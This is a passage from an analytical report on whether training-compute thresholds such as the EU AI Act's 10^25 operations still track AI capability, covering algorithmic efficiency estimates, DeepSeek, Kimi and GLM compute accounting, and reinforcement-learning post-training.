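where C is capability, F is training compute, b is the quality of the methods, and k is how much capability extra compute buys. To find k, they needed models of different sizes that a developer had trained with the same recipe, and they had enough data for three families, all from Meta: Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1. The average k was 0.168. Among leading models b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

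That figure depends heavily on k. The first two Llama families imply rates of 5 and 4 times a year, but Llama 3.1 implies 20, and the full range runs from 1 to 50. Extra compute improved capability less in the Llama 3.1 family, so the equation attributes more of the observed progress to better methods. The researchers could not explain the difference and trust that family's result less. The estimate for the whole industry depends on twelve models from one company, four in each family.

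The highest figures come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit whose researchers study how governments could halt the development of more powerful AI. For MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), Aaron Scher divided the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks, into levels five points apart. At each level he picked out the models that had reached it with less training compute than any before them, and fitted a line through them. The median result was a 16-fold fall per year in the compute needed to reach a given level. An average using weights Scher chose himself gives 57-fold, which he rounds to 60. He expected a 20-fold fall over the following year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

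One of these lines starts with GPT-4, which scores 21.5 on the index and was the first model in the data to pass level 20. From March 2023 to July 2025, the compute needed to reach that level fell by a factor of 8.6 a year. Over those 28 months, that is a factor of about 150, which would reduce GPT-4's 2 × 10^25 to about 1.3 × 10^23. This is the most direct evidence on GPT-4, but it rests on only eight record-setting models. If Scher keeps only the models whose compute Epoch AI is confident about, GPT-4 drops out, the line starts in July 2024, and the yearly factor rises to 40.

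Other choices push MIRI's numbers up. The compute figures mostly leave out post-training, which European law counts. The scores come from each model's highest reasoning setting, so newer models' scores partly reflect compute used when answering. Developers have also had more time to tune recent models to the benchmarks. In the discussion below the post, one critic objected that the method can't be reliable because its results range from 2 times a year at one level to 30,000 at another. But the critic also forecast a fall of about 13 times over the next year for a level near the frontier, so the critic and MIRI disagreed more about the method than about the size of the effect.

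The price of using models provides a check on estimates from training. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of a given benchmark performance falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. After removing the effects of cheaper hardware and competition, it attributes a factor of about 3 a year to better algorithms. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) likewise concludes that measurements from training and from use agree, at close to the 2024 rate.

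Models released around the same time differ widely in how efficiently they use compute, which a single rate of progress doesn't show. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) studied 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Progress shared by the whole field cut the compute needed for a given score on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam, by a factor of 7.5 between early 2023 and late 2024, or three to four times a year. But the compute of the smallest model to pass a fixed low score fell 50-fold among ten major developers, and nearly 8,000-fold with small developers included. Even among models from the same developer and period, one at the 90th percentile used its compute 41 times as efficiently as one at the 10th.

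This spread is as much of a problem for a regulator as the trend. Differences in training compute explain 32% of the variation in scores across all 809 models, and 45% among models from the major developers. With a proxy that weak, a threshold will put many models near it on the wrong side, even in a year when methods don't change.

### Why following is cheaper than leading

The 3-times and 16-times figures partly measure different things. Frontier progress is the extra capability that better methods give the leading developers. Catch-up progress is the fall in the compute a later developer needs to match a capability level that another developer has already reached.

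A follower has several advantages over the leader. It knows that the result is possible, and it may know some of the methods, because leaders publish them or outsiders work them out. It can also use the leader's model to write training data, as in distillation. And some leaders reach a level first by using a lot of compute, so the next developer can easily use less. xAI's Grok 3 was the first model in MIRI's data to pass level 45. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed it about a week later with roughly a tenth of the estimated compute, a gap too large to come from a week's progress in training methods.

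The Rosetta Stone researchers excluded distilled models to isolate the link between a model's own training run and its ability. Scher included them because developers will use existing models to train new ones. For a law with the fixed-level aim, Scher's choice is better, because distillation doesn't make a dangerous model any safer. The compute threshold in such a law therefore drifts at the catch-up rate. For GPT-4's level, 8.6 is a reasonable central guess for the period to mid-2025, although the evidence is also consistent with half or double that rate.

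### The drift formula

If the compute needed for a fixed performance falls by a factor g each year, then after t years

equivalent compute = original compute / g^t

For GPT-4, with an original compute of 2 × 10^25, three years of drift give the following.

| Yearly gain g | Reduction after three years | Compute to match GPT-4 in March 2026 | Time until matching it takes less than 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|
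| 3 | 27 times | 7.4 × 10^23 | 7.6 months |
| 6 | 216 times | 9.3 × 10^22 | 4.6 months |
| 16 | 4,096 times | 4.9 × 10^21 | 3 months |

Even at the slowest of these rates, a developer could have matched GPT-4 with less than the European threshold of 10^25 operations by the end of 2023, well before the Act's duties on model developers took effect in August 2025. If the compute needed falls sixfold a year, a model as good as GPT-4 would by now need slightly less than 10^23 operations, the level at which the European Commission starts to treat a model as general-purpose. DeepSeek-V3 and other capable models trained with less than 10^25 operations allow a direct test of these rates.

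The formula is reliable only if g stays the same over time and at every scale. At 16 times a year, matching GPT-4 in 2026 would take about one sixty-fourth of the compute that GPT-3 used, and a quarter of the amount at which GPT-3's smaller versions began to manage arithmetic. At 60 times a year, it would take 9 × 10^19 operations, which a single Nvidia A100 chip running at full speed could perform in less than four days. No one has come close to training a model that matches GPT-4 on one chip in a week, so the fastest rates must stop applying at some point.

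The 2024 paper gives reasons for caution even at the slower rate. Extended from 2014 to 2023, its result implies a 22,000-fold efficiency gain, but no pair of models in its data shows even a 10,000-fold gain. That may be only because early researchers could not afford the huge runs needed for comparison. But many improvements also depend on scale. A tokenizer or training setting that helps a small model may do nothing for a large one, and transformers can be less efficient than recurrent networks when both are very small. The savings developers find at 10^25 operations therefore may not carry over to 10^21.

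Epoch AI describes an experiment that shows the size of this effect. Researchers trained a modern transformer and an older recurrent network (an LSTM) at several compute budgets. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. Extrapolating to 10^23 gives a gain of more than 20,000 times, nearly all of it from the switch to transformers and the Chinchilla recipe. On this account, much of the measured progress came from using a few old ideas at ever larger scale, and a developer training a small model will not benefit from it. The account is uncertain because the extrapolation extends five orders of magnitude beyond the experiment. Measurements at several large scales would settle the question, and *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists them among the data that researchers lack.

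Some gains also happen only once. After correcting an unbalanced scaling recipe or cleaning up a raw web corpus, a developer has to find something new. Having reviewed all these estimates, Ho guesses that the gain is about tenfold a year, including post-training, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. He adds that his guess could easily change.

### Wider access and a moving frontier

Falling compute requirements help both small and large developers. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes an access effect, in which more developers can reach a given performance each year because it takes less investment, from a performance effect, in which a given investment buys more performance each year. The paper counts cheaper hardware as well as better methods. It gives the example of training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a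 standard test, which cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

If the compute needed to match a given model falls sixfold each year, a developer could match GPT-4 in March 2026 with 9.3 × 10^22 operations. This is the access effect. A developer who used GPT-4's full 2 × 10^25 operations in March 2026 would get performance that would have required 4.3 × 10^27 operations with 2023 methods. This is the performance effect. So if everyone has the same methods, the developer who uses the most compute stays ahead, even as older capabilities spread.

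Pilz and colleagues conclude that dangerous capabilities will most likely appear first in the largest developers' models and reach others later. Overseeing those few developers would then cover the most severe risks, at least for a time. Meanwhile, governments could prepare defences, and the leading developers could help with their stronger models, for example by finding software vulnerabilities before attackers with weaker models do.

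In the study by Mertens and colleagues, compute explains 80 to 90% of performance at the frontier. The compute of the top-scoring models grew nearly 5,000-fold over the period, compared with a 7.5-fold gain from shared progress. A compute threshold is therefore still a fairly good way to find the most advanced models, though it has become a poor way to find every model above a fixed level of capability.

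Two things shorten the interval that Pilz and colleagues rely on. When a leading developer releases a model's parameters, others get the capability without paying for training. According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by about four months on average since January 2026. Some abilities also have a ceiling. Once a model can guide someone through every step of making a weapon, a better model is not much more dangerous for that purpose. A follower that reaches this ceiling has caught up in the respect that matters to a regulator, even if it is far behind in other ways.

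### Hanson's argument about scope

The economist Robin Hanson used the access effect to argue against regulation on his blog, Overcoming Bias, in September 2026. He estimates that the cost of answering a fixed set of hard questions with AI has fallen about tenfold a year for four years, with a range of 3 to 30 times. The number of countries, firms and other organisations that can afford powerful AI therefore rises fast. To keep the same control over AI of a given power, a regulator has to cover more of them each year, "without obvious limit". At first it might need to watch only specialised chips and large data centres, but later it would have to watch ordinary computers too. Hanson also sees no clear boundary between AI and other software, and he expects such an agency to extend its reach over both.

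His figure measures the falling cost of using a model, which partly reflects cheaper hardware, so it does not directly measure how fast a training threshold drifts. But the argument holds for any g above 1. At Heim and Koessler's estimate of $7 million for a run of 10^25 operations, GPT-4's final run would have cost about $14 million. With no change in hardware prices, three years of drift would reduce the cost of a matching run to about $520,000 at a drift rate of 3 times a year, or about $65,000 at 6 times a year. These figures exclude staff and failed experiments, but a rule covering every developer who could pay them would cover a large part of the software industry.

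Barnett (2026), who also works at MIRI, accepts the same premise in *The Closing Window* but draws nearly the opposite conclusion. He writes that a threshold meant to prevent dangerous models must come down as efficiency rises, and that the approach would fail altogether if one consumer chip became enough to train such a model. He wants governments to prepare the necessary controls while large training runs still need large, visible clusters, and he thinks a lasting restriction would also have to cover research that makes training more efficient. Hanson would regard control over research as proof of his point, since it is the kind of expansion he fears. He and Barnett disagree about whether the danger justifies such controls.

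A regulator can keep the number of regulated developers small by aiming to cover only frontier models and raising the threshold, as the Joint Research Centre's experts advised. The increases would have to be frequent. Ansari (2026) notes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that the European threshold is static while the compute used in frontier training runs has doubled about every six months. However, raising the threshold would exempt a model that matched GPT-4 in 2026, even if its abilities were still dangerous.

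Hanson concedes that a frontier rule might make sense if only the most powerful systems are likely to escape control, and if they could restrain weaker ones. But he doubts that the rule would stay narrow if it worked. Holding the leaders back would let others catch up, so more and more developers would count as part of the frontier. At a gain of 6 times a year, a developer with a tenth of the leaders' compute would catch up in about 15 months. Even a rule that slowed no one down would soon have to bind many countries, and Hanson notes that governments have so far given global regulators little power to enforce their rules.

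## DeepSeek-V3 and other capable models trained below 10^25

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, released DeepSeek-V3 as an open-weight model in December 2024. Its pre-training took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the European threshold and a sixth of the estimate for GPT-4. Yet V3 beat GPT-4o, OpenAI's stronger successor to GPT-4, on most of the benchmarks that DeepSeek reported. V3 is therefore a good test of how fast the compute needed for a given ability falls. Several leading open-weight models of 2025 and 2026 also stayed under 10^25 operations, though the largest open-weight models are now close to that threshold or have probably crossed it.

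### How a 671-billion-parameter model stays under the line

V3 is a mixture-of-experts model. In an ordinary transformer, each layer has an attention step, which updates each token using the tokens before it, and then a block of parameters that processes each token separately. A mixture-of-experts model replaces that block with many smaller ones called experts. For each token, a small component called the router scores every expert, and only the experts with the highest scores process the token. The layer then adds up their outputs, weighted by the scores.

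According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), 58 of V3's 61 layers work this way. Each has 256 experts, from which the router picks eight for each token, plus one expert that processes every token. If the router kept picking the same few experts, the others would learn almost nothing, so the training procedure slightly lowers the scores of experts that get too many tokens and raises the scores of those that get too few. V3 has 671 billion parameters in total but uses only 37 billion of them to process each token.

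DeepSeek pre-trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the usual estimate gives

6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations.

If the law counted every expert, as Hooker would prefer, DeepSeek-V3's training compute would be 6.0 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the EU threshold of 10^25. Counting only the active experts gives a figure 18 times smaller, which is below the threshold.

The chip records give a rougher estimate. Pre-training took 2.664 million hours on Nvidia H800 chips, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market with the same peak speed for 16-bit arithmetic but slower links between chips. Using the European Commission's example figures for the H100, that is 4.7 × 10^24 operations. But DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic in an 8-bit format, for which the chip's peak speed is twice as high, and using that speed gives 9.5 × 10^24. Both estimates are below 10^25, but the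 second is so close that a regulator with only the chip records could not have told that V3 was far below the threshold.

After pre-training, DeepSeek used 119,000 chip-hours to extend the length of text the model can handle and 5,000 for post-training, together less than 5% of the pre-training total.

### V3 against Llama 3.1 405B and GPT-4o

DeepSeek compared V3 with other models on 22 benchmarks. The five shown below are MMLU-Pro, GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions), SWE-bench Verified (the share of real software problems a model solves), AIME 2024 (a mathematics competition) and SimpleQA (short factual questions). All scores are percentages.

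| | Llama 3.1 405B | GPT-4o (May 2024) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training compute | 3.8 × 10^25 | unpublished | unpublished | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| MMLU-Pro | 73.3 | 72.6 | 78.0 | 75.9 |
| GPQA Diamond | 51.1 | 49.9 | 65.0 | 59.1 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 24.5 | 38.8 | 50.8 | 42.0 |
| AIME 2024 | 23.3 | 9.3 | 16.0 | 39.2 |
| SimpleQA | 17.1 | 38.2 | 28.4 | 24.9 |

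V3 scored lower than Llama on only one of the 22 tests, by a tenth of a point, and lower than GPT-4o on two. It scored lower than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from the American developer Anthropic, on six, including most of the harder science and software tests. DeepSeek ran these comparisons itself. V3's high mathematics scores are also partly due to post-training on answers generated by one of the company's reasoning models.

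The comparison with Llama is the most useful for a regulator, because both developers published enough to calculate the compute. Meta used 11.5 times as many operations and got the weaker model. The difference was already there before post-training. V3's base model scored 64.4 on MMLU-Pro to Llama's 52.8, and 61.6 to 49.0 on a set of mathematics problems. DeepSeek had raised the share of mathematics and code in its training text, which may account for some of this. Llama's base model was about 1% better at predicting text from a public collection called the Pile, and scaling laws do predict a slightly lower loss from the extra operations.

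### A check on the efficiency estimates

GPT-4's estimated 2 × 10^25 operations is 6.1 times V3's total, and 21 months (1.75 years) separate the two releases. The saving per year is therefore

6.1^(1/1.75) ≈ 2.8.

This is a lower bound, because V3 is better than GPT-4. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests where another model judges the answers, V3 won about 86% of its comparisons with the original GPT-4 of March 2023. A developer who wanted only to match GPT-4 in December 2024 could have used less compute than DeepSeek did.

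The compute needed to match GPT-4 by then depends on how fast training efficiency improved. At three times a year, it would have been 2.9 × 10^24 operations, so V3 would have used only about 13% more than it needed. That is hard to reconcile with V3's lopsided win rate, although the estimate covers only pre-training and some of V3's advantage came from post-training. At six times a year, the figure is 8.7 × 10^23, and V3 used nearly four times that. At 16 times a year, V3 used about 21 times what it needed. V3's results don't show which of the two higher rates is right, because nobody has measured how much compute its extra ability corresponds to.

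The bound also depends on Epoch AI's uncertain estimate of GPT-4's training compute. The minimum rate would fall to 1.9 times a year if OpenAI used half that much, and rise to 4.2 if it used double.

The same calculation gives an implausible result for Llama 3.1 405B. An 11.5-fold reduction in training compute in the five months between the two releases would be about 350-fold a year, and methods did not improve that fast in late 2024. The gap is mostly due to Meta training a dense model and DeepSeek training a sparse one on a different mix of text. Mertens and colleagues found differences of that size among models from the same developer and period, so a regulator shouldn't infer much from any single pair.

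### How close to the frontier was it?

DeepSeek described V3 as comparable to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Dario Amodei, the head of DeepSeek's competitor Anthropic, disagreed the following month in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025), an essay defending American controls on chip exports to China. He wrote that V3 was "not a unique breakthrough" but an expected point on the trend of falling costs, and that DeepSeek had come close to the performance of American models 7 to 10 months older for a good deal less money.

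Even so, DeepSeek's own results partly support him. V3 beat a version of GPT-4o from May 2024, which was seven months old, but the more recent Claude model was ahead on several of the hardest tests. DeepSeek also claimed to lead in mathematics only among models that don't write out long reasoning before answering. This excluded OpenAI's o1 models, then the newest development at the frontier.

His claim about the trend is harder to check. Amodei said Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. If that means $30 million, V3's published cost of $5.6 million was a little under a fifth as much. Ten months of costs falling sixfold a year would explain a factor of 4.5, but a threefold annual fall would explain only 2.5. The rest could come from V3 being the weaker model or from the two companies counting costs differently. Someone who already believed that costs were falling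 well over threefold a year would have expected V3's cost.

*DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025), a commentary from the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, argues instead that the controls may be speeding up Chinese progress, because engineers with fewer chips have to find more efficient methods. Neither side disputes that V3 was cheap to train. Amodei's reading is more worrying for a compute threshold, because a trend lets every competent developer eventually train the same ability below it, whereas a lucky breakthrough would let one company do so for a while.

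### What $5.6 million paid for

The published cost of about $5.6 million is 2.788 million chip-hours at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. DeepSeek warned that this covers only the official training run and leaves out earlier research and experiments on architectures, algorithms and data. Because it is a rental calculation, it also excludes salaries and the cost of buying the 2,048-chip cluster. The figure is for V3, the base model, not the more famous R1, which DeepSeek built from V3 by reinforcement learning and released in January 2025. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) gives the figure with both qualifications.

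Because of these omissions, the price of one training run is a poor guide to the cost of the whole research programme, and so to who can afford to build such a model. A newcomer would also have to pay for the failed experiments, or copy the results of someone who had. When Epoch AI compares developers' final training runs with their total research spending, it matches each period's spending to models released a quarter later, because firms spend research compute months before releasing a model.

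These omissions matter less for the legal count, because the European Commission leaves out roughly the same things. The main exception is private synthetic data. Under the Commission's rules, the operations that the reasoning model used to write V3's training examples should count, but the operations used to train the reasoning model should not.

Heim and Koessler estimated that a run of 10^25 operations would cost $7 million, a figure they called optimistic. V3's pre-training cost $5.3 million for a third as many operations, or about $16 million per 10^25, which is a little over twice their estimate.

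### The open-weight models that followed

To place a later model, an outsider needs two numbers, the active parameters and the training tokens. Where the developer gives both, the compute follows from the formula. If the developer gives only the active parameters, it is still possible to work out how many tokens would take the model to the line:

tokens to reach 10^25 = 10^25 / (6 × active parameters).

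| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Pre-training compute | Tokens to reach 10^25 | Side of the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | 45 trillion | below |
| Kimi K2 | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10^24 | 52 trillion | below |
| Kimi K2.5 | 32 billion | about 30.5 trillion | 5.9 × 10^24 | 52 trillion | below |
| GLM-5 | 40 billion | 28.5 trillion | 6.8 × 10^24 | 42 trillion | below |
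| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10^24 | 128 trillion | below |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10^24 | 34 trillion | below by 3%, before post-training |
| K2-Horizon (largest) | 23 billion | unknown | unknown | 72 trillion | almost certainly below |
| Kimi K3 | 104 billion | unknown | unknown | 16 trillion | unknown, probably above |

*Kimi K2* (2025) gives the numbers for K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Moonshot then built K2.5 by training K2 on about 15 trillion more tokens of mixed text and images, according to *Kimi K2.5* (2026). The table adds the compute of the two runs because European law counts the compute used to produce any weights a developer starts from.

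The figures for GLM-5 come from *GLM-5* (2026), a report by Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University. Its developers rate the model on a par with Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 across eight tests of reasoning, coding and tool use. Zhipu AI, also known as Z.ai, has since released GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, whose training compute is unknown. If they were trained from GLM-5's weights, their totals include its 6.8 × 10^24 operations and would have crossed 10^25 after about 13 trillion more tokens.

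DeepSeek-V4-Pro is the hardest model to place above or below 10^25. Training it takes about 2.9 × 10^23 operations per trillion tokens. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports 33 trillion tokens of pre-training, one trillion tokens short of the threshold. The formula omits some of the attention arithmetic, which grows with the length of the text, and DeepSeek was training V4 on sequences of up to a million tokens by the end. The Commission allows for a 30% error, ten times the remaining margin.

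In post-training, DeepSeek used fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to train a separate specialist model for each of several fields, such as mathematics and coding, and then trained a single model to imitate them all. The Commission doesn't count the compute used to train a teacher model. But it also treats everything a provider does after the start of a large pre-training run as work on one model, and all of these specialists came from the same run. It isn't obvious which rule should apply. If the specialists count, and training them took even 3% as much compute as pre-training, V4-Pro exceeds the 10^25 threshold.

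V4-Flash, the smaller V4 model, is a clearer example of under-inclusion. It was trained with a quarter as much compute as V4-Pro, and less than V3, but DeepSeek reports that it performs about as well as GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0 Pro on reasoning tests when given enough compute per answer. The two V4 models were trained with nearly the same recipe, and V4-Pro's extra training compute helped most with recalling facts. Before post-training, V4-Pro scored 55.2 on a factual test and V4-Flash scored 30.1, while the gap on MMLU-Pro was modest, at 73.5 to 68.3.

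Of these models, Kimi K3 probably comes closest to the frontier, and its training compute may well exceed 10^25. The abstract of its technical report, *Kimi K3* (2026), gives 2.8 trillion parameters with 104 billion active. The launch post, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026), gives no token count, but about 16 trillion tokens would be enough to put K3 over the threshold. With the 15.5 trillion that Moonshot used for K2, pre-training would come to 9.7 × 10^24, just under it. With GLM-5's 28.5 trillion, it would come to 1.8 × 10^25. Training runs have recently been getting longer, so the higher figure is the better guess. Moonshot also claims that K3 turns compute into ability about 2.5 times as efficiently as K2 did. If so, the company used the gain to build a stronger model rather than to stay below the threshold.

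The same reasoning leads to the opposite conclusion for K2-Horizon, which is not one of Moonshot's models despite its name. Its largest version would have to train on 72 trillion tokens to reach the 10^25 threshold, more than twice as many as the longest run in the table. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes the model, and its developers have released the training data, logs and code, so outsiders could replace this bound with an exact count.

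There appears to be no public figure from which to work out the training compute of Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro or Mistral AI's Mistral Large 4, so it is unknown whether either was trained below 10^25 FLOP.

Outsiders can still estimate training compute when a developer discloses little, but the estimates are fragile. Epoch AI put an earlier Zhipu model, the GLM-4 of 2024, at 1.2 × 10^25 operations. It combined the developer's mention of ten trillion tokens with someone else's speculation that the model had 200 billion parameters. If the model had only 50 billion active parameters, the total would be 3 × 10^24, below the threshold. Epoch AI's notes also mention that GLM-4 came close to the leading models of its day, but inferring compute from performance is circular if the aim is to test whether compute still predicts capability.

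The compute used to train DeepSeek's largest models tripled in about a year and a half, from V3 to V4-Pro, or roughly doubled every year. That is slower than the fourfold annual growth of the largest runs worldwide, but fast enough to put the next generation above a fixed threshold of 10^25. Lawmakers who want to cover every model above a fixed level of capability will still miss smaller models like V4-Flash, which have most of the ability of the larger ones but use a fraction of the compute.

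### How far open models trail closed ones

Models below the threshold would worry a regulator less if they were years behind the frontier. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) uses Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, to measure the four-month average lag quoted earlier. The gap was 8 points, about the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In October 2025, Epoch AI had found a slightly smaller gap of three months and about 7 points. DeepSeek estimates that V4-Pro is 3 to 6 months behind, based on the model's results on reasoning benchmarks.

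The true gap may be longer. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares public benchmarks with private ones, whose questions developers have not seen. It concludes that the public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two, which would stretch four months to nearly eight. The post also notes that private tests may overstate the gap, because testers often access open models through outside hosting companies, which may serve degraded versions. Two later measurements on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page are also longer than four months, at about 7 months for a visual test based on assembling IKEA furniture and 6 to 7 months for cyber abilities.

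Scores also don't show whether a model is useful in practice. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, analysts at the research firm SemiAnalysis, argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that nobody did economically valuable work with R1, despite the attention it got, whereas GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can handle many of the coding and agentic tasks behind Anthropic's revenue. On that view, open models have become good enough for people to use for work, and the gap in months on the index doesn't reflect that change.

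A lag of four to eight months gives a regulator some warning. An ability that tests find in a closed model this spring will probably appear in a downloadable one by the end of the year, and nobody can recall a model once its parameters are public. If that model took less than 10^25 operations to train, its developer will not have had to notify the European Commission.

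## OpenAI o1, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5: reinforcement learning after pre-training

In September 2024 OpenAI announced o1, its first reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. Four months later DeepSeek released R1, built from its V3 model. Both companies took a pre-trained model and trained it further with reinforcement learning on problems whose answers could be checked. This stage used few operations compared with pre-training, but scores on hard science and mathematics tests rose by tens of points. More efficient pre-training reduces the number of operations needed for a given ability. Reasoning training also changes which operations matter, and a single total doesn't show this change.

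### Where the operations go

Reasoning training is a loop. The model receives a problem, such as a competition question or a program with a failing test, and writes many attempts at it. A scorer grades each attempt. In mathematics, a short program can compare the final answer with the correct one, and in software, it can run the tests. Where no such check exists, a second model, called a reward model, grades the answer. The training algorithm then adjusts the parameters to make the steps in successful attempts more probable and those in failed attempts less probable. R1-Zero, an experimental model that DeepSeek trained from V3's base model by reinforcement learning alone, improved over about 8,000 training steps.

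At two operations per parameter to run a token through the model and six to train on it, writing T tokens of attempts and then learning from all of them costs roughly

2NT + 6NT = 8NT operations,

where N is the number of active parameters. A reward model of the same size that reads every attempt adds another 2NT, so that the update makes up 60% of the total and writing and grading make up 20% each. Developers may discard some attempts, though. If only a quarter of them reached the update, it would take 1.5NT out of 5.5NT, or 27%, and most of the compute would go on writing and grading text.

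During reinforcement learning, a model generates text one token at a time, which often leaves chips waiting on memory. For its cost estimates, Epoch AI assumes that chips reach 5 to 20% of their peak speed in this stage, against 15 to 35% in pre-training. The European hardware method multiplies chip time by the percentage of peak speed reached. If Epoch AI's range is right, a provider who applied the 50% from the Commission's example to reinforcement learning would overstate that stage's compute by a factor of 2.5 to 10.

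Other inputs to reinforcement learning add little to a FLOP count. *How to scale RL to 10^26 FLOPs*, a set of notes on a blog post by Jack Morris, points out that checking an attempt can mean compiling code and running its tests. This work involves little floating-point arithmetic, but it can run on ordinary processors and delay the whole training loop. Developers also need environments, which are simulated settings with tasks, tools and scoring rules, and buying one adds nothing to a developer's FLOP count. Barber and Denain, writing for Epoch AI's newsletter, cite a September 2025 press report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year.

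Reward models are the largest omission from regulators' compute counts. Building one can mean generating millions of responses and training on them. In a 2025 article, writers from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind note that OpenAI researchers credited reward models and a "universal verifier" for their system's gold-medal result at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. The writers argue that regulators' counts miss the compute for both training and running such models. This is only half true in Europe. The Commission's exception covers training reward models but does not mention running a finished one, so the general rule should count that compute.

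The exception for training auxiliary models is also hard to apply. The European Commission says it holds "whether or not the auxiliary model coincides with the concerned model". If a developer trains one model both to solve problems and to grade answers, the exception would exclude from the count operations that changed the released model's own parameters. But the Commission also tells providers to include all compute that directly contributes to such changes.

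### Large gains on little compute

The same article from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind has the clearest evidence that total training compute understates the capability of reasoning models. While European legislators were drafting the AI Act, pre-training accounted for 90 to 99% of a model's training compute, so the total was a reasonable proxy. GPT-4o scored 48% on GPQA Diamond and 50% on the hardest level of MATH, a set of competition problems. On the same tests, o1-high, which is o1 at its highest reasoning setting, scored 77% and 95%. The article estimates that the reasoning training probably took less than 10% as much compute as GPT-4o's pre-training, and that the same amount used for more pre-training would have changed the scores very little.

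The scores in that comparison were measured, but the compute figures are guesses. OpenAI has not published how much more compute o1 took, and it is not certain that o1 was built on GPT-4o. The claim about more pre-training is also an inference, though data from an earlier section support it. On the capability scale in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, 10% more compute corresponds to about 0.016 points (0.168 × ln 1.1), while GPT-4 and GPT-5 are 1.05 points apart.

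R1-Zero is a better case in one respect, because DeepSeek published enough to calculate its base model's compute. It solved 10% of the AIME 2024 problems at the start of reinforcement learning and 71% after 8,000 steps. The extra training took about a fifth as much compute as pre-training, but this figure comes from the article, not DeepSeek, so it deserves some caution too. Starting from 10% also exaggerates the gain, because a raw pre-trained model has barely learned to answer questions. After ordinary post-training, which included examples from a reasoning model, V3 scored 39.2% on the same test. Measured from that score, the gain is about 32 points, not 61.

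Reasoning models also spend more compute on each answer. Toby Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025) compares Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.6 with its first reasoning model, Sonnet 3.7, which was probably derived from it. With chains of thought of equal length, the reasoning model was only modestly better. Most of the improvement came from chains about 30 times longer, which the older model could not have used productively. Ord concludes that the training mainly made long thinking worthwhile. This still matters to a regulator, because a small number of training operations turned one kind of model into the other.

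### GPT-5 against GPT-4.5

In February 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.5, which was trained with very large-scale pre-training. GPT-5 followed in August and outperformed it on many useful tasks, including coding and search, but probably took less compute to train, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Previous whole-number generations of GPT had each used about 100 times as much compute as the one before. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that GPT-5 would have needed 10^27 operations of pre-training to continue that pattern.

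OpenAI has not published the total training compute of GPT-4.5 or GPT-5. Epoch AI considers the exact numbers uncertain but thinks GPT-5 very likely used less. Outsiders' guesses for GPT-4.5 vary widely. Toby Ord writes in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* that it used ten times as much pre-training compute as GPT-4, which would be 2 × 10^26 FLOP based on GPT-4's estimated 2 × 10^25. *How to update if pre-training is dead*, a discussion on LessWrong, puts GPT-4.5 at 100 to 200 times the compute of Kimi K2, or 3 to 6 × 10^26 FLOP.

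Epoch AI attributes the reversal to the low cost of scaling up post-training. Until about September 2024, most developers used around 100 times more compute for pre-training than for everything after it. With the new techniques, tripling post-training compute helped at least as much as tripling pre-training compute, but added only about 2% to the total. Epoch AI estimates from limited data that reasoning methods cut the pre-training compute needed for a given performance roughly tenfold, though the figure varies by benchmark. In its example, a model that costs $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train could be matched with the new methods for $20 million and $2 million, about a ninth of the total cost.

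OpenAI could have applied the same training to GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI thinks that would have taken too long, since running attempts on a larger model costs more and every new training recipe needs testing. OpenAI was also short of time. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer he believed the company saw GPT-4.5 as worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet and regarded this as a disaster.

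These figures cover only the final run. Epoch AI estimates from press reports that OpenAI's spending on research compute, including experiments, rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, so GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5 did. A regulator tracking the company's total spending would have seen an increase, while the compute counted toward the legal threshold fell.

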